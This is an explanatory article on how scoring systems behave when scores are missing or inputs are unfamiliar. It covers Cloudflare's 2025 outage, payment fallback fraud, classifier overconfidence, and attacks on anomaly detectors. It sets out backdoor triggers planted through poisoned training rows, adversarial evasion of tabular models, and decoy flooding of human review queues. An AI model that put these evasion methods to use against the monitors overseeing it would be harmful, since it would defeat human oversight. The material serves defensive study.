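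The model used about 60 features, and the software on Cloudflare's servers reserved memory for at most 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so either the query must have returned some features more than twice, or the file must have listed more features than the model used. The effect was the same as if every feature had been missing from the file.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from its old proxy, the software that handles each request, to a new one. The new proxy had no code to handle an oversized file, so it crashed, and visitors saw an error page. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, also traced the errors to the moment when bot management tried to evaluate a request. The old proxy kept running, but it could not calculate bot scores properly and scored all traffic 0.

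Cloudflare's bot scores run from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person). A score of 0 is a sentinel value that *Bot scores* defines as "not computed", with a warning that it does not mean the request is safe or human. Few customers normally need to think about this value, because *Bot Management skips* mentions mainly technical requests, such as those to Cloudflare's own internal addresses. During the outage, every visitor to a site on the old proxy had a score of 0.

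The effect on each customer depended on how it had written its rules. The April 2026 version of Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* suggests a rule that blocks requests with a score below 30 unless they come from a known good bot. The page describes this as blocking scores of 1 to 29, but 0 is also below 30, so the rule would block every unscored visitor. The same page also suggests a pair of rules that block a score of exactly 1 and give visitors with scores from 2 to 29 an extra test. Neither rule applies to a score of 0. Two customers trying to stop bots could therefore have had opposite results, with one blocking all its visitors and the other letting in all the bots. Cloudflare's post-mortem reports large numbers of wrongly blocked visitors for customers with bot-blocking rules, and no effect for those whose rules didn't use the score.

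The company makes the opposite choice for its firewall's attack score, which rates how likely a request is to be an attack, again from 1 for malicious to 99 for clean. According to Cloudflare's *WAF attack score*, a request the system does not score gets 100. The recommended starting rule blocks scores of 20 or less, so an unscored request passes. Both sentinels lie just outside the normal range, but a rule that only compares a score with a threshold treats them like any other score. A separate yes-or-no field for "no score" would force whoever writes a rule to decide how to handle unscored requests.

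Other Cloudflare products failed differently. The email security service continued to deliver mail but temporarily lost access to a source of IP reputation data. This made its spam detection less accurate and stopped some checks on newly registered domains, although Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers. Access, which controls who may log in to a company's applications, refused most new logins. This let in no unauthorised users, but it also kept out employees who were trying to log in. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard either, because the login page depended on Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot-checking tool, which had also failed. Customers whose bot rules were blocking everyone therefore had trouble switching them off. Some businesses evidently found ways around the outage. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for them, including who had approved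 emergency routing changes and whether those changes had become permanent.

The engineers first suspected an attack. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, and the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. In the internal chat, staff worried that this was a continuation of the recent very large denial-of-service attacks, which overload a network with traffic. At 13:05 the engineers reduced the damage by moving two services to the older proxy. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new feature files, and by 14:30 an earlier file had restored most traffic. The last services recovered at 17:06.

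Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published a month later, identified two places where a sensible default would probably have spared customers. The software that read the file could have used validated default values, and the proxy could have let traffic through with an acceptable score when the bot module failed. By then, Cloudflare had had a second outage. On December 5, it was raising the amount of each request that its firewall inspects from 128 KB to 1 MB, to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. A related change to an internal tool caused failures for 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

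In spring 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the repairs. New configuration files now reach a small share of traffic first, and the system withdraws them automatically if errors increase. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one, which the company calls "fail stale". If no old file is available, bot management lets traffic through. An old feature file is a reasonable substitute for a few hours, since most bots don't change that quickly. It also helps an attacker less than letting traffic through would, because the model still scores every request.

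### Allow or block when there is no score

If there is no earlier version to fall back on, the operator has to fail open or fail closed. The better choice depends on what each mistake costs and how many of the unscored cases are malicious. Suppose a missed attack costs a merchant $200 and a wrongly blocked customer costs $8 in lost profit. If p is the malicious share of the unscored cases, the average costs per case are:

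allow: 200 × p

block: 8 × (1 − p)

The two are equal when p = 8 / (200 + 8), or about 3.8%. Blocking is cheaper only above this share.

A third option in many systems is to ask for more evidence, such as 3D Secure for a card payment or a puzzle for a suspected bot. Suppose this costs $1 in lost sales per honest customer and stops 80% of attackers. The average cost is then 1 × (1 − p) + 40 × p. The table shows the cost of each policy for 1,000 unscored cases.

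| Malicious share | Allow all | Ask for more evidence | Block all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,000 | $1,195 | $7,960 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $1,390 | $7,920 |
| 5% | $10,000 | $2,950 | $7,600 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $8,800 | $6,400 |

With these numbers, the extra check is cheapest between about 0.6% and 15%. The check works only if it doesn't depend on the part that failed. In the Cloudflare outage, Turnstile went down along with the scores.

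The calculation treats p as fixed, but attackers can change it. Suppose database timeouts normally leave 1,000 payments a day without a score, and 10 of them are fraudulent. Allowing them all costs $2,000 and blocking them all costs $7,920, so the merchant fails open. Fraudsters then find a way to make scoring fail on their own payments, perhaps with an input the software can't parse. Thirty extra frauds a day make blocking cheaper, because 40 frauds cost $8,000. With 200 extra frauds, allowing unscored payments costs $42,000 a day.

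If the merchant switches to blocking, fraudsters no longer have a reason to cause failures, and p falls back to about 1%. An analyst who looks at the recent data would conclude that failing open is cheaper again, but this would be true only until the fraudsters noticed that the policy had changed back. The decision depends on what p would be under the policy being considered, and past data only show p under the policy that was in force.

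The risk of sabotage, by contrast, favors allowing payments that have no score. Suppose an outsider overloads the scoring service for an hour in which 20,000 payments arrive, 200 of them fraudulent. Blocking them all costs $158,400 and allowing them all costs $40,000, so failing closed would let the saboteur cause about four times as much damage. But if fraudsters know about the disruption in advance and send about 600 extra fraudulent payments during that hour, allowing them all costs more.

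These examples suggest that operators should not handle all missing scores the same way. When a sender can make scoring fail for a single case, for instance with a malformed or oversized input, the unscored cases will tend to be malicious, and the operator should block them or demand more evidence. When an internal fault affects everybody, most of the unscored cases are honest, and letting low-value ones through may be reasonable. To treat the two situations differently, the software has to record why a score is missing.

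### Payment cards with unreadable chips

Payment cards show how a fallback meant for genuine failures can attract fraud. The chip on a card generates a new code for every payment, which makes stolen data practically impossible to reuse. The magnetic stripe lacks this protection. If a shop's terminal can't read the chip, it may read the stripe instead, so that a customer with a worn card can still pay. Visa's 2015 guide *Managing Fallback Transactions* describes ordinary causes of fallback, such as faulty software and worn-out readers.

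A year later, Visa's *Mitigating Fraud on Chip Fallback Transactions* (2016) warned that fraudsters were forcing the fallback, usually with counterfeit cards. Fallback payments were becoming less common, but fraud on them was rising. Shops were repairing their terminals, which eliminated accidental failures but not deliberate ones, so p rose even though the fallback rule hadn't changed.

In *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, a briefing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, the economist Fumiko Hayashi (2025) describes the same method, in which criminals copy card data with devices hidden in cash machines and fuel pumps and make counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud on US debit cards cost 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person payments in 2015. It fell to 6.6 cents in 2017 but was back at 9.1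 cents in 2021, even though chips had spread widely. In Australia and France, the figure for all cards was around 0.1 cents. Hayashi suggests that card copying may explain part of the increase, but the data don't separate payments made through the fallback from those at terminals with no chip reader.

The person who allows the fallback often doesn't pay for the fraud. Card issuers are generally liable for counterfeit fraud in fallback payments, but merchants are liable if their terminals can't read chips. A missed attack might therefore cost a merchant with a chip terminal nothing instead of $200, which makes allowing the payment cheaper at any value of p. The card issuer would make the opposite calculation.

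Visa advises merchants to keep the fallback but make it harder to exploit. It recommends trying to read the chip two or three times first, then having a cashier examine the card and handle the payment. Risky purchases such as gift cards should move from self-service machines to staffed tills. Visa also advises merchants to monitor each terminal and to count how often the same card uses the fallback within a set period, such as 24 hours. A broken reader fails with many different cards, while a card with a damaged chip fails at any terminal.

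## Why models give confident answers on inputs unlike their training data

When a scanner skips a file or a scoring service crashes, the operator can at least find out that there is no valid score. There is no such warning when the software can read an input that resembles nothing in the training data, because the model still returns a score, often a confident one. Confidence here means the probability that a model assigns to the answer it rates most likely. A fraud model has to divide 100% between fraud and no fraud, with no option for "this payment is unlike any in the training data". How it divides the 100% depends on the type of model.

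### An impossible account age, scored by two models

Suppose all the accounts in a merchant's training data were between 0 and 10 years old, and older accounts were safer. A logistic model learned:

log-odds of fraud = 1 − 0.5 × account age in years

A small decision tree trained on the same data gives a fraud probability of 0.70 for accounts up to 1 year old, 0.30 for those between 1 and 5 years old, and 0.05 for older accounts.

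A thief now pays from a month-old account whose creation date has been lost and replaced with 0. Many computer systems count time from the start of 1970, so in 2026 the software calculates that the account is 56 years old.

| Account age | Logistic model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (the truth) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 4 years | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 10 years (oldest in training) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 56 years | 0.000000000002 | 0.05 |

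Both models would now approve the payment, but the logistic model is far more certain. Each additional year of account age reduces its predicted odds of fraud by 39%, even beyond 10 years, so one extreme value can outweigh all the other evidence. If the model also includes the device and failed-payment terms from the earlier example, a new device and five failed payments add 6.5 to the log-odds. A ten-year-old account then has a fraud probability of 0.92, but with an age of 56 years, the probability is about one in a billion.

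A tree limits the influence of extreme values because it only checks which side of each threshold a value falls on. The training algorithm chooses thresholds that separate training cases, so none lies above the highest value in the data. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) points out that K thresholds on a feature create K + 1 intervals, and all values in an interval lead to the same prediction. The outermost intervals extend to infinity, so an age of 56 or 5,600 years has the same effect as an age of 10. If the example tree were one term in a boosted model, it would contribute −2.9 to the log-odds. The device and the failed payments would raise the total to 3.6, a fraud probability of 0.97.

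Trees can still be easier to fool than other models. Kantchelian and his co-authors trained several kinds of model to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, then calculated or estimated the smallest change to an image that would make each one fail. The boosted trees and the random forest made errors on at most 0.25% of ordinary test images, but were consistently the easiest to fool. A tree's output is constant between thresholds and jumps at each one, so a tiny change can alter the combined prediction if it crosses thresholds in several trees.

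### Why neural networks become certain far from their data

Many neural networks consist of layers of ReLU units, which output 0 when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear function. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each:

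f(x) = V x + a

Here f(x) is a list with one score per class, and V has one row of weights per class. The network converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class k = e^(f_k(x)) / Σ_r e^(f_r(x))

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what happens when someone multiplies an input by an ever larger number α. Suppose that V has no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost any input x and any ε > 0, there is an α > 0 and a class k for which:

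probability of class k at αx ≥ 1 − ε

As α grows, this probability approaches 1.

In the proof, αx moves along a straight line as α increases. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a line that leaves a region can't return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in one of them. From then on, the score of each class is α × (v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. The gap between the score of the class with the largest v_k · x and every other score grows linearly with α, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. "Almost any" excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie for the largest v_k · x.

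For example, suppose the logit for one of two classes exceeds the other's by 0.3α − 1, where a larger α means an input less like the training data. That class's probability rises from 0.33 at α = 1 to 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.9997 at α = 30.

The condition on V is weak, and Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that normal training would violate it in every outer region. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, but many columns in a business database have no limit if nobody checks them. In experiments with random noise images, the typical multiplier needed to reach 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5 to 28 across datasets. Training to reduce confidence on noise raised the multiplier to 3 × 10¹⁵ for a network that recognised digits, but left it at 9.9 for one that sorted photographs into 100 classes.

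Rescaling the probabilities afterwards can't solve the problem, because the top class's lead over the others still grows without limit as inputs move away from the training data. Radial basis function networks avoid this because they score an input by its closeness to stored training points. Far from all of those points, every score approaches 0 and the classes become almost equally likely.

A wrong unit usually affects only one feature. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the result to this case. If V has no zeros in the region where the input ends up, and the feature's weights differ between all classes, increasing that feature alone pushes the probability of one class towards 1. The paper also considers ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as a warning. Under a similar condition, the usual measures of uncertainty settle at a fixed level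 as the feature grows. An account age that is wrong by a factor of a million may therefore cause no more disagreement than one wrong by a factor of a thousand.

The effect also appears on real records. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from 588 features. They then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record. Most of the models were more certain about the altered records than about the originals. As the multiplier grew, the AUROC for recognising altered records by their uncertainty fell well below 0.5. An operator who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore tend to send the intact records and let the corrupted ones through. Logistic regression also failed this way. Two methods that judge how typical a record is, without predicting an outcome, did better on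 this test.

Overconfidence also depends on the network's design. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) compared models on two large intensive-care datasets and found transformers far less overconfident than two other kinds of neural network.

### Unknown categories, wrong units and contradictory values

Ulmer and Cinà's proof doesn't cover categories such as countries or browser names, because a category can't grow without limit. The model's output for a new category depends on how the software turns that category into numbers. One common method gives each known category its own column, which contains 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An unknown category gets 0 in all of these columns, or causes an error if the developer chose strict settings.

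If one-hot encoding represents an unknown category as all zeros, that feature adds nothing to a linear model's score. Suppose a browser that fraudsters often use has a weight of 1.5. A fraudster who replaces the browser's name with a meaningless string lowers the log-odds of fraud by 1.5. Developers also often leave out the column for one category, which serves as the baseline. An unknown country can then have the same encoding as the baseline country, which may be the merchant's own. A separate "other" column, trained on rare categories, gives the model some evidence about unusual values.

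A wrong unit can produce a value that looks normal. Suppose a model takes amounts in cents, but a new app sends dollars. A $900 order arrives as 900, which the model treats as $9. Sending cents to a model that takes dollars would turn the same order into $90,000, which is much easier to notice. To exploit the first mistake, a fraudster only needs to discover that expensive orders get through more easily in the app.

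Values can be normal individually but impossible together, as when an account is one month old but has three years of purchases. A logistic model adds the two features' contributions without checking whether they are consistent, so a false purchase history can offset the risk assigned to a new account. A tree may use both features, but it isn't trained to detect the contradiction if no training example contained it. It assigns a payment from that account to a leaf whose probability comes from different kinds of customers.

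### What clipping and schema checks catch

Clipping replaces any value outside a set range with the nearest limit. If the merchant clips account ages to between 0 and 10 years, the logistic model treats an age of 56 years as 10. A payment from a new device with five failures then scores 0.92 instead of one in a billion, so the merchant blocks it. Clipping to the range of the training data doesn't change a tree's prediction, since the tree's highest threshold is inside that range.

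Clipping limits the damage but doesn't correct the value. A thief with a month-old account and no other warning signs still gets the score of a ten-year-old account, 0.02 instead of 0.72. If the merchant treated the impossible age as missing and filled in an average of four years, the score would be 0.27, still low enough for approval. It would be safer for the merchant to ask for more evidence, because an account age of 56 years shows that something is wrong, even though the true age is unknown.

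Clipping each value to its legal range doesn't make the whole input resemble the training data. Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of noise images, then clipped them to the legal range. Ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of these images.

A schema check compares each record with a written description of valid data. It can reject text in a numeric field, unknown categories and values outside their limits. It can also test relationships between fields, such as whether a purchase is older than the account, but only if somebody has written the rule. If the amount field is in cents, a $900 order recorded as 900 would pass, since 900 cents is a valid amount. A plausible value that someone had deliberately falsified would also pass.

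### Out-of-range values as backdoor triggers

The empty space beyond the training data is a convenient place to hide a backdoor, because a rule that applies only there has no effect on ordinary cases. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, set the trigger 10% beyond the feature's range:

trigger = maximum + 0.1 × (maximum − minimum)

If account ages range from 0 to 10 years, the trigger would be 11. The attack puts this value in a small share of the training rows and relabels those rows. It was tested on three transformer networks with four datasets, including loan records. Poisoning 3% of the rows was enough for a success rate of nearly 100% in all but one case, whichever numeric feature held the trigger. The attack also worked on XGBoost, which can learn a threshold between the highest genuine value and the trigger.

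A range check would catch this trigger, provided its limits come from knowledge of the business. If software calculates the limits from the poisoned training data, the maximum will be 11 and the check will accept the trigger.

Pleiter and colleagues also built triggers that pass a correct range check. They set three features to their most common values, after confirming that no clean record had all three together. These triggers also usually worked nearly every time, though they sometimes required more poisoned rows. The attack by Tajalli and colleagues described earlier alters both categories and numbers, and clips every changed number to stay between the feature's minimum and maximum. It also worked on models trained with Google's commercial Vertex AI service. A range check therefore forces an attacker to choose a less obvious trigger but doesn't prevent backdoors.

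### Tabular foundation models under natural shift

Tabular foundation models, which predict from labelled example rows without further training, don't follow a simple rule outside the range of those examples. *TabularMath* (2026) tested nine tabular methods on tables based on 100 families of school mathematics problems, including cases whose answers exceeded every answer in training. Tree ensembles can't predict above the training maximum, and they got at most 0.2% of these answers right. The foundation model TabPFN v2.5 continued the trend in the examples beyond that maximum, with a median R² of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. But only 7.8% of its answers were exactly right, so even a roughly correct prediction can be useless where the precise number matters.

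For classification, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared nine models, including four versions of TabPFN. They used three datasets in which the new cases came from a different group than the examples:

| Task | What differed in the new cases |
|---|---|
| Will a borrower repay a home equity loan? | Share of borrowers who repay |
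| Does a child have high levels of lead in the blood? | Household poverty |
| Will a person vote? | Region of the US |

The drop in AUROC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 and was largest for the lead data. The researchers conclude that every model got worse on the new cases, but they also report that some did slightly better in some tests. The loan dataset had only 278 test cases from the original group, so few that chance alone can easily change an AUROC by 0.03, more than the average drop in the study. Models pretrained on real tables were more accurate than those pretrained on synthetic ones, but their performance fell at least as much.

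### The same kind of model under attack

The AUROC drop of 0.06 in that study occurred without anyone trying to fool the models. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked TabPFNv2 and another foundation model, TabICL, on data about credit applications, phishing links and intensive-care patients. The attacker could see the model and its example rows, and change the features of a new case within a fixed distance.

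The attack first changes the features in the direction that increases the model's error fastest, and repairs any value that breaks the rules of the data, such as a negative salary. If this fails, a genetic algorithm generates many variants and keeps those that come closest to fooling the model with small, valid changes. A schema check with the same rules would therefore accept the altered cases.

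The defence changes the example rows instead of the model. The researchers divided the rows into five parts, attacked one part while the model used the other four as examples, and replaced the attacked rows with their altered versions, keeping the correct labels. They did this for each part, for up to 20 rounds. The table shows the percentage of cases in the class of interest, such as phishing links, that each model recognised before and after the attack.

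| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabPFNv2, altered examples | 60.4 → 41.2 | 96.2 → 69.4 | 70.7 → 51.5 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| TabICL, altered examples | 60.3 → 39.6 | 97.3 → 75.6 | 76.2 → 54.7 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| STG (a neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

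The defence helped much more than retraining the foundation models' weights on attacked cases, which raised TabPFNv2's result on the credit data only from 9% to 12%. But how much it helped depended on the attack used to prepare the examples. With examples prepared using only the first, faster stage of the attack, TabPFNv2 recognised 14.7% of the credit cases under the full attack, rather than 41.2%.

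These are worst-case results, because few real attackers can see the example rows. An attacker who built a substitute model from only a tenth of the rows reduced TabPFNv2's result on the credit data to 46%. But keeping the rows secret isn't reliable protection, because altered cases designed to fool VIME, an ordinary neural network, reduced that result to 9.9%, almost as low as the direct attack did.

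The figures can't be compared directly with Loza and colleagues' results, since the datasets and measures differ. But there is a general reason why a model can do well under natural shift and badly under attack. The two tests measure different quantities:

natural shift: average over new cases x of error(x)

attack: average over cases x of the largest error(x + δ) that any allowed change δ can cause

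Suppose a fraud model wrongly approves 1% of the possible versions of each fraudulent payment. If fraudsters happen to start sending different versions, the model still catches about 99% of them. But a fraudster who can try 500 independent versions has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one approved, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

A model that is weaker under attack can score higher on ordinary accuracy measures. On the phishing data, TabPFNv2 had an AUROC of 0.992 with the original examples and 0.989 with the altered ones. An operator who chose by AUROC would pick the version with the original examples, which recognised 25% of phishing links under attack, compared with 69% for the version with the altered ones.

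## Out-of-distribution detectors and attacks on them

A model can be confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data, so many systems add a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to check whether the model should decide. The detector gives each input a familiarity score, and if the score falls below a threshold, the system ignores the model's answer and sends the case to a human reviewer or a fallback. An attacker can try to get an unfamiliar input past the detector or make the detector reject ordinary inputs.

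### Four familiarity scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the model's confidence in its top answer:

S(x) = max_k p_k(x)

The energy score uses the class scores f_k(x) before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(f_k(x))

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so the familiarity score is −E(x). Suppose a model assigns class scores of 10 and 7 to one payment and 3 and 0 to another. The softmax depends only on the gap between the scores, so both payments have an MSP of 0.95. Their energy-based familiarity scores are 10.05 and 3.05, because energy also reflects the overall size of the class scores.

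The other two scores measure distance from the training data. Here z is the list of the input's features, or the internal representation that a neural network computes from them. The Mahalanobis distance is:

D(x) = min_k √((z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k))

μ_k is the average of class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The nearest-neighbour distance is simpler:

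D(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training example. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but the system has to store the examples and search them.

The Mahalanobis distance can detect contradictions between features that a range check misses. Suppose account age and number of past purchases have a correlation of 0.9 within a single class. An account two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1 from the class average. An account two standard deviations below average in age but two above in purchases has a distance of 8.9, although each of its values is just as far from average as the first account's.

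### Thresholds and false alarms

Operators usually set the threshold using familiar data, because they can't collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input. A common choice is the 5th percentile of the scores on held-out familiar cases. The detector then accepts 95% of familiar inputs and wrongly flags 5%, which is its false-alarm rate.

Researchers often report FPR95, which in most of the studies below is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when it also accepts 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. FPR95 is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, but it measures the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses.

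A false-alarm rate of 5% can be too high for a busy system. Suppose a merchant receives 20,000 ordinary payments a day, plus 40 fraudulent ones that are unlike any in the training data. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector with an FPR95 of 25% flags 1,000 ordinary payments and 30 of the frauds, so fewer than 3% of the flagged payments are fraudulent. If staff can review only 250 cases a day, the merchant might lower the false-alarm rate to 1%. The detector would then flag 200 ordinary payments, but perhaps only 20 of the frauds.

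New customers can make false alarms more common than the merchant expects. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested detectors on 14 tables, mostly using the foundation model TabPFN v2. All the test rows came from people, merchants or time periods that were absent from the model's example rows. The detectors had to accept rows from known classes and reject rows from unknown ones. The average AUROC was 0.566 for MSP, 0.580 for energy, 0.712 for Mahalanobis distance on the raw features and 0.742 for nearest-neighbour distance.

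On one table, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.51 for known classes from new sources, and 0.76 for the unknown class. A detector based on confidence would therefore reject legitimate inputs from new sources before it rejected the unknown class. Ordinary tests miss this problem because they split rows at random, which puts the same people in the example rows and the test rows. On six of the tasks, random splitting raised AUROC by 5 to 16 points.

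Wu and colleagues' own detector estimates how legitimate newcomers normally score by removing some groups from the example rows and scoring them using the rest. It combines the model's confidence with three distances and reached an average AUROC of 0.818. None of their tests involved an attacker, and a detector that tolerates newcomers would also help a fraudster with a new account.

### Making a strange input look familiar, or an ordinary one look strange

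Let S(x) be the familiarity score and δ a change no larger than ε. The two attacks are:

strange input made to look familiar: choose δ to maximise S(x + δ)

ordinary input made to look strange: choose δ to minimise S(x + δ)

The first attack makes the model decide when it shouldn't. An attacker can do this without any calculation by withholding values. Suppose the software fills missing values with averages before computing the Mahalanobis distance. If the fraudster with the new account and many purchases hides the account's age, the distance falls from 8.9 to 4.6. If they hide both values, it falls to 0, and the payment looks more typical than almost any real one. Including missingness indicators in the distance would prevent this, unless missing values were also common in the training data.

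The second attack sends cases to reviewers or to the fallback. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes more precise versions, against systems that learn which of several experts should decide each case. One sends the case to any unintended expert, and another sends it to an expert the attacker chooses. A fraudster might choose the most lenient reviewer.

### Overloading human review

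At the 1% false-alarm rate, the merchant's detector flags 220 payments a day, and its staff can review 250. An attacker now adds 400 decoys a day, harmless payments designed to look strange. The backlog after t days is:

t × (220 + 400 − 250) = 370t

After five days, 1,850 cases are waiting, more than a week's work. The merchant had spare capacity for only 30 cases a day, so even 31 decoys a day would make the backlog grow.

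Payments usually can't wait a week. If every case needs a decision the same day and staff choose cases at random, they review 40% of them. The rest, about 12 of the 20 flagged frauds and 119 of the 200 ordinary payments, go to the fallback. If the system fails open, the 12 frauds get through, and if it fails closed, the merchant turns away 119 honest customers.

Reviewing the strangest cases first could make things worse. If all the decoys look stranger than the frauds, they fill all 250 places and staff see none of the frauds. Lowering the threshold until only 250 payments are flagged has the same result. The second kind of attack can therefore achieve the aim of the first without disguising any fraudulent payments.

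Limiting how many cases from one source enter the queue helps if many decoys share a source. Suppose the decoys come from ten devices and the merchant reviews at most three payments from each. Only 30 decoys then enter the queue, bringing the total to exactly 250, and the merchant can demand more evidence for the other 370. The limit doesn't help if the attacker uses hundreds of devices, or if an outsider disrupts a data source so that ordinary customers' payments look strange. Disruption that affected 2% of the day's ordinary payments would produce about 400 extra cases.

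### How common scores perform under attack

Most experiments on attacked detectors use images. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) showed that leading detectors could fail badly when attacks made familiar images look unfamiliar or unfamiliar images look familiar. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) found that attacking both kinds of image at once harmed detection much more than attacking only the unfamiliar ones. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of birds, the AUROC of one detector based on a vision transformer fell from 0.687 to 0.105.

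Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a detector that checks whether a prediction survives small changes. It makes six altered copies of an image, by rotating it two degrees, changing its brightness or contrast, adding noise, blurring it or compressing it. The consistency score is:

C = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 − D)

Here S is the share of copies that keep the original label, and D is the average change in the model's confidence.

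The researchers used 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and ran each test three times with 500 images. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image in repeated small steps to increase the classifier's error. It could change each pixel by at most 2, 4 or 8 brightness levels out of 255. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing clean images from attacked ones.

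| Score | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Shift in internal representation | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

MSP's AUROC of 0.023 means that, given a random clean image and a random attacked image, the model was more confident about the attacked one about 98% of the time. The attack makes the model very confident in a wrong answer, so a filter for low-confidence images would mostly remove clean ones. The best detector in the table uses the same six altered copies as the consistency score, but measures how far they move the network's internal representation instead of how its answer changes.

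This attack did not account for the detector. Kalita and Singh then designed one that also rewards stable predictions across the six copies, and tested it on four of the networks. The first figure in each cell is for changes of up to 4 levels, and the second for up to 8.

| Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98%, 100% | 0.81, 0.76 |
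| 1 | 70%, 86% | 0.67, 0.67 |
| 5 | 6%, 9% | 0.09, 0.05 |

With a weight of 5, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but most of the attacks no longer changed the prediction. Kalita and Singh conclude that their attacker can rarely fool both the model and the detector. But in the middle row, with changes of up to 8 levels, 86% of attacks still changed the prediction, and the detector was only moderately better than guessing. The researchers did not test stronger attacks on the score.

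The consistency score also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It took 8 to 15 times as much computing time as MSP on one group of networks and was worse at identifying those networks' ordinary mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.819 compared with 0.876. It was also worse than MSP at detecting unfamiliar images. An operator might therefore use it only where attacks are likely.

### Smoothing the score

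Smoothing makes a detector less sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes by averaging out their effect. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add random noise to 25 copies of an input and compute an existing familiarity score for each. Their method, ROSS, uses the median M of these scores and their typical distance from it, σ. The final score is:

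min(T, M) + max(0, M − T) × (1 + λ / σ)

T is the 5th percentile of M on familiar data, and λ is a small constant, usually 0.05. Inputs whose median score M is above T get a bonus that is larger when the scores vary less. For example, with T = 0.6 and M = 0.9, the final score is 1.2 if σ is 0.05 and 0.975 if σ is 0.2.

The bonus can improve the ranking of inputs, but it only raises scores that are already above T. If the operator uses T as the threshold, the bonus therefore changes no decisions, and the median alone provides the protection.

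Stoica and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and tried to make detectors mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones and unfamiliar images for familiar ones. One of the detectors, fDBD, measures how far an image is from the boundaries between classes. The table shows AUROC averaged over several sets of unfamiliar images.

| Detector | Familiar images made to look strange, 2 levels | Strange images made to look familiar, 2 levels | Familiar images made to look strange, 8 levels | Strange images made to look familiar, 8 levels |
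|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| MSP with ROSS | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| fDBD | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

ROSS protects about equally well against attacks that raise an input's score and attacks that lower it. An earlier method, PRO, lowers each input's score as far as it can before judging the input, and is much weaker against attacks that raise the score. With fDBD and changes of up to 8 levels, PRO reached 0.54 against attacks that lower the score and 0.20 against attacks that raise it.

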